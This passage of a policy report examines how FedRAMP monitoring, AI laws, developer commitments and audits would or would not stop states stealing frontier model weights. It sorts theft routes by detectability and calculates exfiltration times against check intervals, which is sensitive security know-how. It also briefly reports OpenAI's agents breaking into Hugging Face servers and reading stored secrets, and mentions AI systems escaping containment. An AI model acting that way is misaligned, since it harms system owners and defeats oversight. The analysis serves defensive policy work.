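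One of the first was GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department had reviewed and begun using it by early 2020, and FedRAMP received the application that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. They agreed to start with email alone, but former reviewers told ProPublica they never got enough detail even for that. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process.

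Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with the company at a meeting that December. In 2024 Waterman, newly appointed, restarted the review with a different team, which got through only two of the many services. The team found fundamental problems, including with "timely remediation of vulnerabilities and vulnerability scanning", which a provider is supposed to do between assessments. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

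FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. It imposed conditions and attached a report to warn agencies of unknown risks. In its summary, the team explained that refusing would affect agencies already using the service.

ProPublica based its account on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The companies dispute parts of it. Microsoft said it had provided "comprehensive documentation", fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of its authorisation. Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP said the diagrams had always been incomplete because there was no standard for drawing them. GSA didn't answer questions about GCC High but said the programme had since strengthened its oversight.

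According to a former reviewer, the two independent assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they couldn't get enough information to assess the service properly. Kratos still recommended the service in its official assessment. Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would sign off on a product it couldn't fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to respond. If the reviewer is right, a government customer who read only the official assessment would have had a much more favourable view of the service than FedRAMP's staff did.

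The reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure, and none of this shows that it wasn't. But a 2025 ProPublica report suggests what a review of documents can miss. It revealed that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. The Justice Department, which bars foreigners from such work unless it grants a waiver, learned of this from the press. Microsoft acknowledged that the written security plan for GCC High didn't mention foreign engineers, though it said it had told Justice officials before 2020. Microsoft has since ended the practice. An automated check that compares a service with its security plan would not have found the problem, because the plan didn't mention the engineers.

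The case also raises the question of whether FedRAMP would carry out its threat to revoke certifications after 7 March 2027 if the provider were large. Revoking the certification of a small provider that ignores its email has little effect on agencies. But the team that reviewed GCC High in 2024 decided that it couldn't realistically refuse a service that several agencies already relied on, and a large provider that misses the new deadline could expect similar treatment.

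## Would FedRAMP-style monitoring stop a state from stealing model weights?

FedRAMP-style monitoring probably would not stop a state from stealing model weights, even if FedRAMP enforced its rules against every provider. The rules are meant to protect government data, so they do not cover most copies of a model's weights. A developer could run the same checks on every copy, but they would reveal only some of the ways to steal weights, and a thief could often finish copying between two checks. Monitoring would be much more effective against less capable thieves.

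### Which copies FedRAMP covers

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires an assessment to include every server, database or other resource that is "likely to handle federal customer data", and anything else likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. According to the audit firm Schellman, "Nothing else has to be in your boundary." The rule already applies to new 20x certifications and will apply to new Rev5 ones from 1 January 2027.

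The rule doesn't mention model weights, so whether a copy is in scope depends on where it is. Servers that process federal employees' questions handle federal data, so they and the weights on them are in scope. The process that sends new model versions to those servers is probably in scope too, because an intruder could use it to plant software on them.

FedRAMP monitoring probably doesn't cover a training cluster. OpenAI, for example, promises not to train models on data from its government customers, so their data shouldn't reach the cluster. Copying the weights from there wouldn't affect the government's data.

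The cluster should arguably be included, because someone who tampered with a model during training might make it leak what federal employees type into it. But the rule covers only resources "likely" to have such an effect, and the provider initially decides which ones those are. Protecting the weights from tampering also wouldn't necessarily protect them from theft, since a developer could check that nobody had altered a file without restricting who could read it.

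The incident reporting rules have the same focus. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires providers to judge whether an incident affects federal customer data, or is likely to. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the new definition no longer covers a merely "potential" loss. If a thief stole a developer's weights from a training cluster and no federal data was involved, the developer would apparently not have to tell FedRAMP. If the thief got in through the government servers, the developer probably would, because the thief could have read the federal data there.

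In August 2025, FedRAMP started a fast track for AI chat services, but its criteria don't directly address model weights. The criteria in FedRAMP (2025) include single sign-on and demand from at least five large agencies. The most relevant one is a guarantee that model information learned from a customer's data won't leave that customer's environment without permission.

### Which AI developers hold certification

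OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API platform had received FedRAMP 20x authorisation at the moderate level. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes these as separate versions of the products, with their own address for API requests. They offer all the flagship GPT models available to commercial customers, so the same weights presumably also run on OpenAI's commercial servers, outside the authorised service.

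Google develops AI models and also provides cloud services. According to Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*, Google Cloud and Google Workspace hold certification in Class D, the highest class. Gemini for Government is part of the Google Cloud certification and has had a separate 20x certification in Class B since January 2026. The Google Cloud certification also covers the infrastructure that Google Cloud runs on. If Google trains Gemini on the same infrastructure, assessors may have tested some controls that also protect training, but the overview doesn't list a training system.

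According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, Claude for Government is part of a service for which Palantir, a data analysis company, has obtained FedRAMP authorisation at the high level. Agencies can also use Claude through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, in environments with high authorisation. Claude Enterprise and Anthropic's own API have no FedRAMP authorisation, though Anthropic is seeking one for Claude Enterprise. FedScoop reported that Elon Musk's xAI was seeking high authorisation for Grok in 2026, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor.

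Anthropic explains its arrangement by saying that "AI models are software components, not cloud services". FedRAMP certifies the cloud environment where a model runs. Selling a model through several clouds can put its weights in several certified environments, which gives a thief more places to attack.

The fictional developer in the earlier example kept its weights in five places. FedRAMP would cover one of them, the rented inference servers, and only those that serve the government. A state could ignore those servers and look for the least protected copy.

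A developer could fix this without waiting for FedRAMP by adopting the scope rule and replacing "federal customer data" with "model weights". The rule would then cover the training cluster, the research storage, the outside evaluator and the staff machines. Providers are already allowed to send FedRAMP material about systems outside their certified service if they mark it clearly, but FedRAMP doesn't certify those systems.

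### What the checks could reveal

With that wider scope, the checks would cover every copy the developer knew about, but they would still mostly look for known flaws and wrong settings. The table keeps RAND's nine groups and sorts its 38 ways to steal weights by whether such checks could reveal the weakness before a thief used it. RAND didn't sort them this way, so the placements are judgements, and some are debatable. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers know about and the maker doesn't.

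| Group (number of routes) | Checks could reveal | Checks could partly reveal | Checks could not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code on the developer's systems (4) | Flaws with a patch that nobody installed; reported flaws without a full patch | | Single zero-days; a large supply of zero-days |
| Using stolen logins (4) | Passwords that are easy to guess or crack | Tricking staff; exposed passwords and keys; widening stolen access | |
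| Defeating the access controls (4) | | Weak encryption or login methods; bugs in the access software; stolen secrets, such as signing keys | Deliberate backdoors |
| Going around the main defences (3) | Wrong settings | Less secure copies; less secure ways to log in | |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | | Flaws in machine-learning software; sabotage of that software; prompts that make a system run code | Reconstructing a model from its answers; training an imitation on them |
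| Networks and signals that are hard to reach (3) | | Entering networks cut off from the internet; wiretaps | Signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access (7) | | Planted portable devices; access to devices kept elsewhere | Reaching the machines; evading guards and locks; defeating protective hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Suppliers (3) | | Products and services the developer uses; outside code in its software | Suppliers that hold information |
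| People (5) | | | Bribes; extortion; planted job applicants; pressure on the organisation; access the organisation approved |

By this count, the checks could reveal four routes, partly reveal 17 and miss 17. Although few, the four are important because they include some of the most common ways in. CISA's red teams got into two organisations through web servers running outdated software.

Automated checks vary in how much they can cover. A program can search the developer's code for passwords, but it can't search a server that a researcher has rented privately. It can confirm that traffic is encrypted, which makes a wiretap much less useful, and that USB ports on sensitive machines are disabled. The USB check is useful because, according to RAND, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

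A scanner compares software with a list of known flaws, so it can't find a zero-day. The checks could still limit the damage by confirming that someone who breaks into one system can't easily reach the next, as the FedRAMP 20x indicators require. RAND's experts disagreed especially strongly about how feasible it is for attackers to use many zero-days, and about signals leaking from equipment.

An employee who takes a bribe or gives in to threats already has a valid login and the right permissions. An automated check would find nothing wrong, though it could show that 300 people can read the weights when only 20 need to. Cutting access to those 20 would give a foreign intelligence service fewer people to approach. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study of research know-how, participants rated approaches through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Weights are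 easier than know-how to protect from such approaches, because an employee can remember an algorithm but not a terabyte of numbers.

Checks also don't prevent distillation, in which a company sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted seven Chinese labs doing this to Claude and described fake accounts and proxy networks. The copy is imperfect and the weights aren't taken, but the imitator gets some of the model's abilities while the original's servers are working as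 documented.

Monitoring would do better in the table if the developer also ran frequent penetration tests, which can find combinations of weaknesses that no single check covers.

### Intrusions at AI developers so far

Public reports describe several thefts from AI companies, but none of the reports below describes an intruder copying a leading model's weights. RAND counted two leaks, from Meta and Mistral, that put weights into circulation.

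In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI is not thought to have lost training data, algorithms or customer data. The company told its staff and board but not the public, and the New York Times revealed the breach in 2024.

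In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP claimed to have taken 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach linked to a contaminated software development kit, but said its core systems and users' data were unaffected. This account comes from the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), an AI-generated summary.

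The theft from Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data, may have been larger. Tom's Hardware reports in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* that the hackers allegedly took about 4 terabytes and that Meta paused its contracts with the company. Knowledge from a data breach also helped outsiders use Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted. Anthropic could still cut them off because they had access to the model but not its weights.

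The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71* describes a wave of attacks on the software that AI companies depend on, including the one that reached Mercor. Google's threat researchers attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea. That attribution is the clearest sign in these reports of a state's involvement.

FedRAMP's checks would have struggled to catch the Mercor attack in time. The poisoned versions of LiteLLM were online for 40 minutes. If checks run every three days, the chance that one falls within that window is less than 1%, and even then there would not yet have been a reason for a scanner to flag them. A later check could have found them, which would have helped with cleanup.

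Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, fully controlled at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. A person with those secrets might have got much further.

The public record is probably incomplete. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, points out that no current law requires developers to disclose publicly when their AI systems escape containment, so a company's silence doesn't show that nothing happened. Secret theft is even less likely to become public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never been revealed.

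### How long a copy takes

Weights are unusual among secrets because the file is so big. RAND expected leading models to take up terabytes and to keep growing. The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection:

t = 8S / r,

where S is the size in bytes and r is the speed in bits per second. For an illustrative file of 1 terabyte and a speed of 1 gigabit a second, t is 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

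The table compares how long copying takes with the longest intervals FedRAMP allows between checks of machines. Each percentage is the chance that at least one check happens during the copying if the thief starts at a random moment.

| Speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Check every 3 days (20x, Class C) | Check every 7 days (20x, Class B) | Check every month (Rev5, Classes C and D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
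| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 31% | 13% | 3% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | Certain | Certain | 31% |

Even these figures overstate how well the checks would detect theft, because a thief with a valid login may not have changed any setting the checks test. To notice the theft itself, the developer has to watch the traffic as it happens.

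Live detection can be fast enough to stop a theft. At the water utility that CISA tested, staff contained the first intrusion within about 20 minutes. In that time, a thief copying at 1 gigabit a second could take 150 gigabytes, or 15% of the file, which is unlikely to be much use as a model. But the government organisation in the same exercise never noticed CISA's team, and Microsoft took about six weeks to detect Midnight Blizzard, which is long enough to copy the whole file at any speed in the table.

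Limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold model weights gives defenders more time to notice a theft. Anthropic described such limits in 2025. By the formula, the limit for a 1-terabyte file has to be about 2 megabits a second if defenders need 45 days to notice an intruder, and about a quarter of a megabit a second if they need a year, as F5 apparently did.

Limits that low are practical for a single server, because a server that writes 1,000 tokens a second sends out only about 4 kilobytes of text a second. But a service that writes a million tokens a second across all its servers sends out a terabyte in about three days, and an intruder who controlled enough of those servers could hide the weights among the replies. The developer would therefore have to watch the total output as well as each server's, and look for replies that aren't ordinary text.

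Some large transfers are also legitimate. A developer that offers its model through Amazon and Google has to send them the weights, and may send a version to an outside evaluator. A thief who could use one of those approved channels would avoid the limit. An insider who could plug in a memory card would avoid it too, and a 1-terabyte card is smaller than a postage stamp.

FedRAMP's timing rules set no limit on how fast data may leave, but they work well alongside such a limit. If an engineer raised the limit for a legitimate transfer and forgot to lower it again, a check every three days would find the mistake quickly.

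### Where monitoring makes a difference

The best argument for monitoring is that it shortens the time a weakness stays open. If a weakness appears at a random time, the average wait for the next check is half the interval between checks, or about six months with yearly checks. With a check every three days and a repair within two, the weakness stays open for about three and a half days on average, roughly a fiftieth as long, plus the time needed to evaluate it.

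This helps much more against an attacker who probes the system occasionally than against a team that probes it every day. If ten such weaknesses appeared in a year, one would be open on about 35 days, and the team would probably find most of them. An OC4 operation has 100 specialists and a year to look. Software that searches for openings automatically also makes daily attempts easier for other attackers.

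Monitoring also makes attacks more expensive. RAND gives $500,000 as an example estimate of the cost of a serious browser zero-day. If closing the easy routes forced an attacker to buy one, it would use up half of an OC3 operation's $1 million budget, but only 5% of an OC4 operation's $10 million and 0.05% of an OC5 operation's $1 billion. The cost of each theft is often even lower for a state because, as RAND explains, states develop such tools and use them many times.

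Monitoring therefore seems most valuable at SL1 and SL2, where the likely attackers are hobbyists and individual professionals who rely heavily on known flaws and careless settings. It should also help considerably against criminal groups at SL3. But SL3 is also meant to withstand disgruntled employees, and the checks don't reveal any of the five routes that work through people.

RAND lists compliance with FedRAMP's High baseline as one of dozens of measures for SL4, which seems about right. Without the checks, a state would have an easy way in, but a developer that relied on them would still be open to attack through its staff, suppliers and hardware. Against the OC5 operations that SL5 is meant to withstand, the checks would probably do little more than change the attackers' route. Even this assumes a foreign state acting in secret. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect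 if the intelligence services of the developer's own country have a history of operating against targets at home.

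## What do AI laws and developers' commitments ask auditors to establish?

FedRAMP's rules protect government data, so a duty to protect model weights must come from elsewhere. Several laws and voluntary agreements now cover the security of leading AI models, and the developers have made their own commitments. Most of these are concerned with whether a developer has security practices and follows them.

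| Text | Claim it asks for | Attackers it names | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Presence, operation and some evidence of resistance | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and others the developer expects | Security reviews and red teams, with room for alternatives | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Presence and operation | "Internal or external parties" | None required | In force since January 2026 |
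| New York RAISE Act | Presence and operation | No class of attacker | None required | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presence and operation | "Internal or external parties" | Yearly independent audit | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever other state laws require | None | Optional | Signed; main duties start in 2028 and 2029 |
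| White House accord | Operation | None | External auditor or evaluator | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

### The EU's security goal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice lets them show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

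Under the safety chapter, a developer must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do. The developer then chooses defences to stop them.

The code doesn't explicitly require a developer's security goal to cover attacks by states. The developer of a leading model would struggle to argue that it expects no such attacks, but developers write their own goals. An appendix lists ways to check the defences, including outside security reviews, red-team exercises and bug bounties, and developers may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. If a developer's goal mentions only criminals and insiders, a red team that imitates criminals would be enough.

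### California and New York

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises SB 53 as requiring large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". That phrase covers everyone from a hobbyist to an intelligence service, so it doesn't specify how strong the practices should be. Publishing the framework establishes that the practices exist, and complying with it establishes that they operate, but no outsider has to confirm either.

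An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring protections suited to the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient, well-resourced intruders who often work for states. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same core template as SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The legislature originally included an audit requirement in the act. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the requirement was "quietly stripped" after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

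SB 813, one of California's two newer laws about auditors, tells a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". An auditor applying that definition to model weights would check the practices in the developer's SB 53 framework.

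SB 813 also states that no developer has to hire such an organisation. Developers still have some reason to, because a court may treat an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant evidence if someone sues them over harm from their AI. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June draft contained a tougher "advanced safety standard" that called for demonstrable outcomes. The final act has no such standard.

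AB 1405 regulates AI auditors' independence and honesty but doesn't tell them what to test. It creates a public register of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from selling covered audits after that. The final version only stops auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client while the audit is under way, whereas an early version would have stopped them from taking one within 12 months of the audit.

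### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois is the first state to require an outside audit of leading AI developers. SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

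The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the signed one, calls for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The requirements include following the published framework, which has the same clause on unreleased weights as SB 53. The auditor therefore mostly compares the developer's conduct with its own promises, as a SOC 2 auditor does.

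Suppose a developer promises to limit access to its weights, log every login and review the logs weekly. The auditor finds that it did all three. If a state then steals the weights through a zero-day vulnerability, the developer has still complied, and the audit report was correct.

The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations", but the law sets no minimum for these assessments. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the "storage" of a model, so theft from storage arguably counts, and an auditor might therefore ask whether anyone had tested the defences.

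Other details of the engrossed bill make it a weak test of security against states:

- The auditor needs experience of working with experts in "the safety of frontier models". An auditing firm could meet this without employing anyone who has ever broken into a network.
- The clause covers "unreleased" weights. This probably means weights that the developer hasn't published, but the bill also uses "release date" for a model's launch. A developer could argue that the clause stops applying once customers can use the model.
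- Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a quiet copy by a foreign intelligence service would apparently not have to report it under that heading.

The bill improves on SOC 2 in other ways. Developers choose and pay the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can require the auditor to read it on site. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, so outsiders will know more about these reports than they do about SOC 2 reports. The bill also bans developers from making materially false statements about how they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

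### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. It sets up four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

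The outside auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Accountants use almost the same words to claim that controls operate.

The accord's controls are meant to monitor models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's agents did that at Hugging Face. The quoted passages don't mention outsiders stealing a model, so an auditor could do everything the accord asks without examining how a developer stores its weights.

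The accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement carried in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist.

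Audit firms have criticised the accord for leaving out rules on auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut. Both pieces come from firms that sell audits, but the allegations against Delve suggest that their criticism is justified.

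### What the developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that ties security to how dangerous their models become. All three revise these policies often.

Anthropic has been the most specific about attackers. The ASL-3 standard in its 2025 policy, which Anthropic put into effect that May, was meant to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, for example with novel attacks or by recruiting insiders, and a small number of other groups with state-level resources. In RAND's terms, it covered roughly OC3 but not the more serious OC4 operations or any of OC5. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

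In its 2025 policy, Anthropic also said it expected independent checks to involve a sample-based audit of whether its controls operated, and broad tests by expert red-teamers. The audit would support a claim that the controls operated. The red-team tests come closer to showing that the controls would resist attack, but only by the attackers that the standard covered.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that outside auditors should regularly validate the company's security controls, both for compliance with standards and for robustness against the threats OpenAI has identified. Robustness is the right thing to check, but OpenAI itself identifies the threats, and the framework doesn't specify a class of attacker that the controls must defeat. If OpenAI didn't list the techniques that state attackers use, an auditor would have no obvious reason to test the controls against them.

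The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's security levels. They recommend about SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities they cover and about SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Because SL4 assumes state attackers, the framework indirectly includes them. But the SL4 recommendation applies only once a model reaches that capability, and the framework doesn't ask an outsider to confirm that Google has reached the recommended security level.

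There is little public evidence that any of the three developers has asked an outsider to confirm that it could resist an attack by a state. Their SOC 2 and ISO certificates mostly cover products. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents was much more thorough, but it examined how the agents had behaved. It used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Few non-profits could pay for that themselves, which makes it hard for an outside reviewer to be fully independent.

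### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much an audit of an AI company proves. Auditors would verify the company's claims and judge its practices against regulations, industry best practice and its own policies. They would cover risks including model theft.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
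|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice; the recommended starting point |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less on the company's word | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Findings on the full range of systems, processes and risks, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
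| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors lacked the technical tools and organisation for the top two levels, and called for research and pilots to develop them. AAL-4 is hard because, to rule out serious deception, an auditor would need to know that no hidden cluster holds another copy of the weights and that the logs are genuine. Most of the evidence for this comes from computers that the company controls.

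The levels measure confidence in a finding, and RAND's levels measure the strength of the attacker. Suppose an auditor is 90% sure that a developer follows its practices, and that those practices would stop a certain state operation 20% of the time. If the operation always succeeds when the developer doesn't follow them, the chance of stopping it is

0.90 × 0.20 = 18%.

If controls that operate as claimed have a 20% chance of stopping a skilled attacker, an audit that makes the auditor 99% sure they operate raises the chance that they both operate and would stop the attacker to only 19.8%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a higher AAL on a claim of operation does little to establish resistance. To establish resistance, the auditor would have to examine the 20% estimate.

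The treatment of time is a clear improvement on existing audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". Each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. In the earlier example, the finding that contractors need a second login factor would depend on the login system staying unchanged, so the migration on 20 October would have cancelled it. The customer would not have needed a bridge letter. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automated monitoring. Illinois requires only a yearly audit and does not require findings to expire between audits.

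Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. California can also remove auditors from its register for misconduct, but nobody has to commission the audits it regulates. Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods and looking for payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. Some of them work for METR and other organisations that assess AI developers, so they may gain from more auditing.

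### AICPA's new AI certification

In October 2026, AICPA announced a certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI systems. The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Two contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for AIUC.

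An insurer has more reason than most to care whether a certificate predicts losses, because it pays when the certificate is wrong. But the description is about the risks a business runs by using AI, such as an agent making a costly mistake. A bank that deploys a chatbot loses little if a state copies the model behind it, so the bank's insurer has little reason to ask how the developer protects the weights.

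### Does any of this require a test against a state?

As of December 2026, none of these texts would require anyone to test whether a state could steal a developer's weights. The EU code comes closest, because a signatory that includes states in its security goal must adopt defences that meet the goal and should check them by red-teaming, among other methods.

Developers could also create the obligation themselves. If a developer wrote in its framework that its practices would withstand an OC4 operation, an Illinois auditor would have to ask from 2028 whether the developer had evidence for that. Developers have good reason not to write this, since they would risk a finding of non-compliance, and perhaps a fine, that a competitor with a vaguer framework would avoid. State laws could remove the advantage of being vague by requiring every framework to name the attackers it is meant to stop,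 as the EU code does.

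## Which tests come closer to measuring resistance?

No AI law yet requires a test against a simulated state attacker, but financial regulators already require something similar of large banks. In threat-led penetration testing, hired attackers study which groups are likely to target a particular bank, imitate their methods, and try to reach its most important systems without its defenders knowing about the test. The test covers the bank's people, procedures and technology together, whereas, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), an ordinary penetration test often covers one system in isolation.

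Britain's version, CBEST, has run since 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) maintains a common European method, TIBER-EU. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires significant institutions to run such tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), though authorities can exempt an institution if they think a test isn't justified.

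### From intelligence to repair

The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides a test into four phases. The first takes about six weeks. The regulator names the services it wants tested, such as payments, and the bank proposes the systems that support them. The two then agree on what the attackers should try to do, such as altering payment records. The bank then hires an accredited intelligence provider and testing provider. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the test, because defenders who expect an attack are more alert.

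The intelligence provider spends about ten weeks working out who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, such as employees' names, exposed servers and leaked passwords. It uses these findings to write scenarios based on real attacks. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the scenarios must include a disrupted service, altered data and stolen information.

The testers then attack the bank's live systems for about 14 weeks, above the TIBER-EU minimum of 12. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or access to an internal network, so they can try the later steps too. The control group can stop the attack at any time if it might damage a system.

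After a TIBER-EU test, the defenders write their own account of what they noticed, and both sides replay the attack. They then try out alternatives together, which testers call purple teaming. In CBEST, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources. The bank writes a repair plan, and the regulator tracks progress on it for six to 12 months or longer.

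Threat-led penetration tests have no pass or fail result. Under DORA, the authority issues an attestation at the end, but it concerns whether the institution followed the testing rules, so a bank whose testers reached every target could apparently still receive one.

The bank still chooses and pays the testers, as it would an auditor. But the regulator approves the scope, follows the attack and sees the report. CBEST providers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left out vulnerable systems or warned its defenders. DORA lets some institutions use their own staff as testers, but they must hire outsiders for at least every third test.

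| | SOC 2 Type II | CBEST | TIBER-EU and DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether controls were suitable and operated | How far a skilled team gets and whether the defenders notice | The same |
| Who sets the target | Management | The regulator and the bank | The bank, with the authority's approval |
| Frequency | Usually yearly | When the regulator asks, or by agreement | At least every three years under DORA |
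| Duration | Usually covers 12 months of records | 9 to 12 months on average | Up to 6 months of preparation, at least 12 weeks of attack, and often 18 weeks or more to finish |

The ECB gives cost and the resources required as the reasons for the three-year interval. As a rough estimate, five testers working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks would put in 2,400 hours. At $60 an hour, their labour would cost $144,000, not counting intelligence, planning and reviews. By comparison, Delve's final quote to one customer for a SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 and a penetration test was $6,000, though that is a poor benchmark for a good audit.

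### What the British tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, written with the other financial regulators, summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers and other financial firms. The testers simulated attacks by states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Testers exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, and credentials stored in spreadsheets or open file shares. Some firms gave administrator and service accounts too much access, or didn't separate their development systems from their live ones. Others had poorly tuned alerts, or helpdesks that barely checked who was calling. SOC 2 auditors commonly test controls over most of these areas. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* pointed out that the gaps persisted even in "the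 world's most regulated institutions".

The firms also scored their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and on average exceeded their targets in every area. Using intelligence and keeping passwords out of spreadsheets are different skills, so both results can be right. But a regulator who saw only the scores would have had a more favorable view of these firms than the testers did.

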